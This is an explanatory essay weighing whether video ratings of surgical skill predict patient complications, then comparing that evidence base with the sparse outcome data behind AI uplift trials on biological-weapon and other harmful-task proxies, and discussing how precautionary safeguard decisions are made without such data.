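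Data on robotic pancreas surgery suggest that practice raises surgeons' skill scores. In *Video Grading of Bile Duct Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy Predicts Bile Leak*, surgeons who had done more robotic joins between the bile duct and the intestine earned higher OSATS scores (P < 0.001). Surgeons who did more than 20 of the operations a year also scored higher, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for total experience and other characteristics. The correlation between experience and scores was about 0.29, so experience explained only a small part of the variation in scores.

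Varban and colleagues compared sleeve outcomes among Michigan surgeons grouped by their bypass ratings. The top-rated surgeons did 240 weight-loss operations a year and the bottom-rated did 105, yet their sleeve patients had almost the same complication rates. If volume alone had caused the threefold gap in complications after bypass, some gap should have appeared after sleeves too.

The number of operations a surgeon does each year may matter mainly when it is low. Among 16,547 sleeve patients in a 2011 registry, those whose surgeons did more than 50 weight-loss operations a year had lower odds of complications (odds ratio 0.80) and reoperation (0.69) than those whose surgeons did fewer. Michigan's bottom quartile of surgeons averaged twice that number, so they may already have gained most of the benefit of practice. In Illinois, the lowest-rated surgeons did only about three colectomies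 a year, so volume is a much stronger alternative to skill as an explanation there.

### Case mix

The Michigan and Illinois researchers used risk adjustment to account for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what the registry recorded. The Illinois researchers used the national registry's standard list of patient factors. To protect privacy, they collected no information about the patient in each video, and they asked raters to assume that the operation was for cancer. A surgeon could therefore get a low rating because the patient's abdomen was badly scarred, with no adjustment for that difficulty.

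Unrecorded differences between patients can also hide some of the benefit of skill, if colleagues send the best surgeons the hardest cases. We can look for this in the two rectal cancer trials, because the researchers recorded the stage and position of each tumour. In the top quartile, 63% of patients had received chemotherapy and radiotherapy before surgery, compared with 35% in the bottom quartile. Cancer had reached the lymph nodes in 60% and 32%, respectively. The top surgeons still finished faster, in a median of 178 minutes compared with 290, and more often removed the specimen intact.

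The top quartile's patients were, however, slightly younger (median age 63 compared with 68) and slimmer (body mass index 25 compared with 27), and a slim patient's pelvis is easier to work in. These differences could be due to chance, and they are small next to the differences in treatment and stage. Case mix is therefore a poor explanation for the better specimens in these trials, but it remains a possible one in the registry studies, where nobody recorded how hard each operation was.

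### Hospital and team

Surgeons share nurses, anaesthetists and wards with their colleagues, so a good hospital can make all its surgeons look good. *Safety culture and complications after bariatric surgery*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a survey of operating-room nurses and surgeons at 22 Michigan hospitals. Hospitals with a stronger safety culture had significantly fewer serious complications after weight-loss surgery. Those where nurses thought teamwork was poor tended to have the most.

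This is the same state and kind of surgery as in the bypass study. If skilled surgeons choose hospitals with good teams, or if good teams make surgeons look smoother on video, part of the bypass result is due to the hospital. The Los Angeles Times reports that the best-rated surgeons did not necessarily work at teaching hospitals, but teaching status is a crude measure of a hospital's quality. In the Dutch weight-loss data, differences between hospitals accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in severe complications as differences between surgeons.

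The fairest test would compare surgeons who work in the same hospital. The Illinois study had 17 surgeons in 11 hospitals, which allows only six independent comparisons between colleagues. Its model accounted for each surgeon's hospital, but no model can separate a surgeon's effect from the hospital's when only one surgeon there was rated.

### Technique

Surgeons also choose how to do an operation, and one surgeon can copy another's choice without becoming more dexterous. In the Michigan sleeve study, 83% of top-quartile surgeons reinforced the staple line with strips of material (buttressing), and 83% checked the new stomach with a camera passed down the throat. None of the bottom quartile did either. Each quartile had about six surgeons, so 83% means five of six.

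In related Michigan data on 6,915 sleeve patients, reinforcing the staple line, by buttressing or by sewing over it, was associated with about two fewer bleeds per 1,000 operations. If five of six top surgeons gained that benefit and no bottom surgeon did, the top quartile would have about 1.7 fewer bleeds per 1,000. Reinforcement might therefore explain about 40% of the actual gap between the quartiles, which was 4.2 per 1,000. The share would be smaller if some of the bottom quartile sewed over their staples instead of buttressing.

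Technique also involves trade-offs that a single skill score cannot represent. In the same data, surgeons whom peers rated higher for completely freeing the top of the stomach had fewer bleeds (1.0% compared with 2.1%) but more leaks (0.16% compared with 0.05%), which are rarer than bleeds but often more dangerous. Buttressing was also associated with about one more leak per 1,000.

A hospital deciding how to improve has a strong reason to find out whether the benefit comes from dexterity or from buttressing, though the difference hardly matters to a patient choosing a surgeon. Buttressing is much easier to teach than gentle tissue handling.

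### What one chosen video represents

In the Michigan bypass study, each participating surgeon chose one recording of their own work, and a panel of 33 surgeons rated an edited version of it. One self-chosen recording gives little evidence of how much a surgeon's work varies, or of how they perform in difficult cases they left out.

Having ten or more raters watch each video does not remove the variation in a surgeon's performance from one operation to the next. In *Reliable assessment of operative performance* (Bilgic, Watanabe and colleagues, 2016), supervisors used GOALS to score 18 trainees in 65 assessments of keyhole operations. Differences between trainees accounted for 66.1% of the variation in scores, differences between the same trainee's cases for 31.6%, and differences between raters for 2.3%. Scoring more operations per trainee would therefore make the scores more reliable than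 adding raters would.

Bilgic and colleagues concluded that a reliable score needs at least three operations. Their percentages imply a reliability of about 0.66 for one operation, 0.80 for two and 0.85 for three. Practising surgeons would probably need more operations, because they are more alike than trainees. If the variance between them were a third of that between trainees and everything else stayed the same, one video would have a reliability of about 0.39, and reaching 0.8 would take seven videos. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because Bilgic's supervisors knew the trainees, and having already formed an opinion of a trainee makes scores look more consistent than they are.

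Selecting which recordings to submit can also change how surgeons rank, because those with more recordings have more to choose from, as in the English training scheme. The ranking would not change if every surgeon sent a recording equally far above their usual standard. Suppose a surgeon's scores vary from one operation to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of 20 recordings would be about 0.56 points above that surgeon's average, and the best of five about 0.35. The difference of about 0.2 points is a third of the standard deviation between the Illinois surgeons, and it would favour surgeons who operate often even if they were no more skilled.

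The Illinois surgeons had less scope for this, because nine of the 17 had never recorded their keyhole operations before. The researchers asked for a representative video, but they accept that the volunteers may have been better than average, or weaker surgeons who wanted feedback. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about their kidney surgeons. Neither group tested this directly by comparing each surgeon's chosen video with a run of consecutive operations. There is also no standard way of preparing the videos. According to *An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment*, raters may watch segments or whole operations, and may be trained reviewers, crowds or software.

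Both rectal trial protocols called for a recording of every keyhole operation, so surgeons were not supposed to choose which videos to submit. Scores still varied widely, which suggests that the spread of ratings in other studies is not only due to which videos surgeons send. But the 99 videos from the larger trial covered only 46% of its keyhole patients, and some operations were never recorded. If teams were less likely to record operations that went badly, the trials had some of the same selection bias.

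### Complications that skill should not affect

A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause should not affect but the rival explanations would. Urinary infections, for example, have little to do with how well a surgeon sews. If highly rated surgeons had better results because of healthier patients or better wards, their patients should also have fewer urinary infections. A rating that is related to leaks but not to urinary infections is therefore more likely to measure technique.

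The table applies this test to three studies. The rectal figures in the last two columns come from subtracting the number of patients with a surgical complication from the number with any complication.

| Study | Complications linked to technique, bottom quartile | Top quartile | Other complications, bottom quartile | Top quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colectomy, Illinois | 29.5% | 22.9% | 24.3% | 21.5% |
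| Rectal cancer trials | 28.1% | 3.3% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| Gastric bypass, Michigan | 4.6% (surgical site) | 1.04% | 3.91% (lungs) | 0.71% |

The Illinois researchers drew up their two lists of complications before the analysis. Skill scores had a correlation of −0.51 with complications that technique could cause, such as bleeding and reoperation, and −0.20 with the others. We would expect this pattern if the scores measured skill. But with 17 surgeons, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.62 to 0.31, so the two correlations may not really differ.

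The researchers describe the list of unrelated complications as containing 15 of the 17 events in "any complication", yet its average rate was 23.6%, compared with 18.0% for any complication. The rate could not be higher if the list contained only those 15 events, so it probably included others. The list also contained sepsis, which a leaking join can cause.

The evidence from the rectal trials is clearer. Surgical complications, such as leaks and wound problems, were much less common in the top quartile, while about a fifth of patients in each group had only other kinds of complication. If the top surgeons' patients had been healthier, that share should have been lower among them too. But each group had only about 30 patients, so a moderate difference in that share could have gone undetected.

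In the bypass study, the gap in lung complications was at least as large as the gap in complications at the surgical site. The odds of a lung complication were 5.7 times as high for the bottom quartile's patients. Woods and colleagues found a similar gap across medical complications, with a pooled odds ratio of 0.23 favoring the more skilled surgeons. In the bypass study, that category included pneumonia, kidney failure and heart attacks. On a strict reading, these results mean that something other than skill separated the two groups of surgeons.

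Surgical skill may still affect medical complications, which would make them a bad negative control for this operation. A leak can lead to sepsis, kidney failure and a long time on a ventilator, and slow surgery means more time under anaesthetic. But operating time can explain only a little of the gap. In Favazza's study of robotic operations, each extra minute multiplied the odds of a complication by 1.007. Surgeons in the bottom quartile took 39 minutes longer over a bypass, which would multiply the odds by about 1.3. The rest would have to come from leaks and other surgical problems, or from differences between the patients and hospitals. Comparing medical complications only among patients who had no surgical complication would help separate these explanations.

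Two other Michigan results suggest that differences in patients or hospitals did not cause the gap after bypass. There was no gap among the same surgeons' sleeve patients, although either cause should have produced one there too. Scally and colleagues also found that the top surgeons' patients did not lose more weight in the following year, although they should have if they had been healthier or more motivated. Neither result is decisive, because a weak hospital may have worse outcomes only after harder operations, and a patient's motivation to diet has little to do with the risk of pneumonia.

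### Coaching

An experiment would avoid most of these problems. If researchers improved surgeons' skill and their patients then had fewer complications, volume, case mix and the choice of video would be very unlikely to explain the drop. Birkmeyer told Reames in 2013 that an important open question was "to what extent is this problem fixable?" He said colleagues in Michigan were already working on coaching for surgeons across the state.

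Trainees' ratings have risen while their complications have fallen, most clearly in the Mayo Clinic's hernia trial. Practising surgeons have less room to improve, but coaching can raise their ratings too. In the randomised trial *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*, nine surgeons received AI-based coaching on gallbladder removal and nine taught themselves. Between the first and fifth operations, the coached surgeons' median score rose from 31 to 40 and the others' from 34 to 38. In the fifth operation, seven coached surgeons earned a good score for the critical view of safety, the step meant to prevent bile duct injury, compared with one of the others.

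That is a large change in an important step, but the trial was too small to show a reduction in injuries. At the rates in the FLS study of insurance claims, 90 gallbladder removals would produce an average of less than 0.5 bile duct injuries.

Gains from training are less certain elsewhere. The 2026 pilot *Trachomatous trichiasis surgeons appreciate using HEAD START for extended training* tested extra training for surgeons who correct eyelashes turned inwards by trachoma, an eye infection. Skill scores out of 20 rose by an average of 1.3 points for the 15 surgeons who had the extended training and 0.5 for the 13 controls. But one surgeon gained eight points and another lost nine. A surgeon's skill is unlikely to fall that much between two assessments, so much of the change in individual scores probably came from the cases or the scoring.

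The Michigan coaching programme, which ran from October 2015 to February 2018, is the closest thing to a test on patients. Surgeons took part as coaches or learners, or did not take part, and the researchers compared each group's complication rates before and after the programme began, adjusting for trends over time. Most surgeons liked the programme, and many described changes they had made to their practice. Learners' operating times fell by 14 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 22.3), while the other groups' times hardly changed.

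Complications did not fall significantly. The relative risk was 0.91 for learners (0.64 to 1.17), 0.99 for coaches and 1.15 for surgeons who did not take part (0.83 to 1.47). The ratio of the learners' relative risk to that of the surgeons who did not take part is 0.79, with an interval from about 0.53 to 1.18. This is consistent with coaching reducing complications by as much as 47% or increasing them by as much as 18%. Because surgeons chose whether to join, even a clear difference might have reflected who volunteered rather than the effect of coaching.

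Outcomes can also improve without any sign of better technique, as they did when the Yale urologists received feedback on their videos. The programme in *Improving surgical outcomes through surgeon specific reporting* may be another example, since deaths fell but procedure-related readmissions did not.

A convincing trial would be hard to run because any benefit is likely to be small. In Illinois, surgeons who scored one point higher had about three fewer complications per 100 colectomies. If that link were entirely causal and coaching raised scores by 0.3 points, the complication rate would fall from 18% to about 17.1%. A trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and more because patients share surgeons. A trial that coached only the lowest-rated surgeons could be smaller, since they have more to gain, but those surgeons did so few colectomies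 in Illinois that the trial would need many of them.

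## Why is there so little outcome data for tests of harmful tasks?

Researchers have been able to collect data on the link between surgical scores and complications, however uncertain that link is. Surgery is legal, so surgeons can agree to let others film and score their work. It is also common, so one registry can follow thousands of patients. A camera records the operation, one named surgeon is responsible for it, and registry staff find out what happened to the patient. If any one of these had been missing, Birkmeyer and colleagues could not have compared ratings with complication rates.

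AI companies and governments have a similar problem, with almost none of these advantages. They want to know whether AI systems would help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, and they test this with stand-in tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), highly consequential decisions about releasing AI models depend partly on such tests, even though test conditions differ from real use. These tests need to be checked against real outcomes as much as surgical scores do, but there is hardly any outcome data.

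### Why nobody can check the scores

Nobody can carry out the real act as an experiment, because it is a crime and could kill people. Real cases are also too rare to provide much data. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, which would mean about one such outbreak every 330 years.

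Smaller attempts are probably more common, but the people who make them hide, and those who give up may leave no trace. Unlike a surgical registry, which includes failures, a list of known attacks does not show how many people tried.

Secrecy further limits the evidence. Governments have good reasons to restrict the details of weapons cases, and AI companies publish little about their own tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine results from public tests of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks. Four are listed without a sample size, and only one has public data.

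Building a weapon also takes many steps in a row, so results for single steps are weak evidence of the effect on the whole project. Suppose a project has five steps, and AI raises a novice's chance of completing each one by a factor of 1.2, from 50% to 60%. If success at one step is unrelated to success at the others, the chance of completing all five rises by a factor of 2.5, from 3.1% to 7.8%. But if the same people succeed at every step, it rises only from 50% to 60%.

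### How uplift studies work

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Usually, researchers randomly assign some participants to use only the internet and others to use the internet and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the AI group's performance by the other group's, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift and a ratio of 2 means people did twice as well with AI. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether people add anything or just pass on its answers.

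*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, describes uplift studies as potentially closer to the real risks than benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. How close they are depends on the endpoint, the result researchers measure.

In many studies, participants write a plan for carrying out an attack or making a dangerous agent, and the endpoint is the grade experts give the plan. RAND, a US research organisation, ran such a study with 15 teams and found a ratio of 0.94, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the P value as 0.64 and notes that the AI models dated from summer 2023. OpenAI tested 100 people on research tasks related to biological threats and found a ratio of 1.15, which was also not statistically significant.

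Later ratios are higher but vary between trials. The AI company Anthropic ran trials that asked participants to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another, and only the first was statistically significant. Since the same model can get such different results on the same kind of task, it is hard to say whether a newer model's 2.5 is a real improvement.

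In one of the newest trials, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Beam or another AI model, Kimi K3. One expert graded the plans on 14 weighted indicators. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, and cites the small sample and a large outlier as reasons for not concluding more. But these limitations also make its negative conclusion less certain.

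Experts' grades of plans for harmful tasks resemble peer ratings of operative video, except that nobody can compare the grades with results. An expert may mark a plan down for an error that would not matter in practice, or miss an error that would make the plan fail. Agreement among several experts would show only that they share a view of what a good plan looks like.

### From answers on a screen to work at a bench

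Other studies use questions with known answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Much of the result depends on just ten people without science backgrounds, who answered the questions in six of the eight sets. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice.

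Someone who can answer a question correctly may still be unable to do the work, so a few researchers have tested people on harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

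The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77) or the internet alone (76). The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The tasks modelled parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

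When the trial began in June 2025, the AI group could use Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 (Google), and OpenAI's GPT-4 series, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

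Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had.

Other results slightly favoured AI. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), with a one-sided P value of 0.059, or about 0.1 in the usual two-sided test. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more of the AI group than the internet group reached that step. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated an uplift of 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) for a typical task.

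The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The gap between Zhang's 4.16 and Hong's 0.79 supports this, especially since both trials used AI models from about the same time. But the trials had different people doing different tasks, so they can't show whether someone who does well on the computer also does well in the laboratory.

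### What the null result means

One explanation for Hong's result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation by reading the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had asked for several materials, and 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones in their last attempt, while another four used the wrong method.

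That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the others, so 41% could be too high for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the AI often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If so, Hong's result partly reflects the quality of AI in mid-2025, and a new trial could find more uplift.

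Choosing the task is also difficult. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because a task that most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. But as Hong's trial shows, if hardly anyone in either group succeeds, there are too few successes to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest splitting the work into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one. This gives more data on each step, but less information about whether anyone could complete the whole project.

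### Cyberattacks, fraud and persuasion

Some other harmful activities leave more evidence than biological weapons do. The table compares them on the conditions that make research on surgical outcomes possible.

| Condition | Surgery | Cyberattacks and fraud | Political persuasion | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can legally study the real act | Yes | Only with the target's permission | Usually | No |
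| The act is common | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone records it | Yes | Partly, since some victims never notice or report it | Partly | Rarely |
| Researchers know who did it | Yes | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Researchers can learn the outcome | Yes, from registries | Partly, from reported losses | Partly, from surveys | Rarely |

Companies hire security testers to try to break into their networks. Researchers could first score these testers on a practice challenge and then see whether the scores predicted who broke in, much as studies of surgeons compare video ratings with complication rates. The cybersecurity trial in Vaccaro and colleagues' list used only a practice challenge. Meta gave 62 of its own volunteers a hacking challenge and found no significant difference in performance with AI.

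Employers can run a similar test for fraud by sending their own staff fake scam emails and counting how many people respond. Persuasion is even easier to study, because an experimenter can measure people's opinions before and after they read a message. How they later vote is harder to observe, so a change in opinion is only a proxy for an effect on an election.

Criminals do not take the tests, so their scores are missing even when police or insurers know the losses they caused. Researchers could compare AI models instead, checking whether reported attacks rise after the release of models that score higher on hacking tests. But reported attacks also depend on how many criminals there are, how good defences are and how willing victims are to report. With only a few major releases a year, these influences would be very hard to separate from the effect of the models.

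### Deciding without a criterion

Some researchers think that proxy tasks are good enough for precautionary decisions. In an article published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of Hong's co-authors argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards take months to build. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that complete tests of a dangerous task may be impossible for ethical or financial reasons. It describes setting the pass mark with a safety buffer, so that a test gives a warning some time before an AI system reaches the dangerous level.

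Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, and they want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the uplift is small enough to dismiss. By that standard, Hong's trial does not show that the AI models were safe. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience as a protection.

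Precaution can make sense even when the risk is very uncertain. As a rough example, suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a tenth of outbreaks that each do $1 trillion in damage. It would pay for itself if the yearly probability of such an outbreak were above 0.01%. The middle half of Parry's forecasters gave probabilities from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, but most of that range is above 0.01%. Most of them could therefore agree to buy the safeguard despite disagreeing widely about the risk.

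The opposing view is that without data on real outcomes, a test result cannot be converted into an amount of real risk, whether or not the test finds an effect. Zhang's figure of 4.16 does not mean that AI would make attacks four times as likely, because an attack also depends on laboratory work, materials and how many people want to try. Hong's null result also does not mean that the added risk is zero. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, similarly notes that halving an AI's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm from its abusive text. In surgery, where researchers can compare scores with outcomes, simulator scores were much more strongly related to clinicians' behaviour than to patients' outcomes.

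*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about the particular AI models, participants and task it used. In its article, METR supports precaution but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

A trial could avoid part of this problem if its task were easier than the real one in every respect. Failure would then be good evidence that the same people, with the same AI, could not do the real task. Hong's trial was easier in some respects, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and separated the work into tasks. But it was harder in others, since participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. A real attacker might have years and a skilled partner, so people who failed in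 the trial might still succeed outside it.

The case for precaution is strongest for measures that have small downsides and that companies can reverse, such as filters on dangerous requests. It is weaker for measures with large downsides, such as withholding a useful model, because the right decision then depends on how large the risk is. METR's article notes that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it controls if a later trial finds a problem, but it can't take back a model's weights, the files used to run it, once it has released them and others have copied them.

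### Partial substitutes

Past attacks are the closest thing to real outcome data. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. The FBI concluded that a US Army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. These two cases fit the view that expertise matters, but they are too few to show how much. Nobody tested the people involved beforehand, and the record leaves out attempts that never came to light.

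AI companies see some possible attempts earlier, because they monitor how people use their models. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026. In each, the company blocked scientists who had used Claude for biology research that concerned it. Such records could show what people ask for, but not what the AI's help would have led to, because the company stepped in, just as supervisors step in before a trainee surgeon harms a patient. The records also leave out anyone who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer.

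Expert forecasts can turn a trial result into an estimate of risk. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a new version of Hong's trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. This fivefold difference in laboratory success roughly doubled their median estimate of the risk of a huge outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

However, the same forecasters had predicted Hong's results badly. Their median forecasts of the success rate were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists among them, who knew the most about the laboratory work, expected 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same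 and nine raised it. Their estimates now take the laboratory data into account, but they are still guessing how likely laboratory success is to lead to an outbreak.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating proxies on harmless tasks first. Researchers would describe each task by features such as its complexity and the knowledge it needs, then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25 between the two, which is a low threshold, since simulator scores correlated about as strongly with patient outcomes.

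Their worked example also depends heavily on assumptions. It gives a proxy for a biological threat an 88% chance of being valid, based on a similarity of 0.78 to the real task and a formula whose values they assumed for illustration. With the same values, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. To replace those values, researchers would need data from pairs of tasks, but they can't collect any for the harmful task in each pair. They would have to fit the formula to pairs of harmless tasks and assume that it also holds for harmful ones.

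Harmless experiments with known results provide outcome data, though for a narrower question. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The AI model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis, and OpenAI can then compare the forecasts with the actual results. But 21 results give only a rough measure, since a model that was right about 15 of them could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 89%. The test measures the AI's judgement about an experiment, not whether a person could carry it out.

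A study more like the surgical ones would have novices write a plan for a harmless procedure, have experts grade it, and then have the same novices carry out the procedure in a laboratory. This would show how well the grades predict practical success, which neither Zhang's nor Hong's trial could show. METR puts the cost of Hong's trial at $1.9 million, most of it fixed, so adding a graded plan to a future trial would probably be cheap. The study would test only whether grades predict laboratory results, and only for a harmless procedure, but that would be useful because much of the evidence on harmful tasks consists of graded plans.
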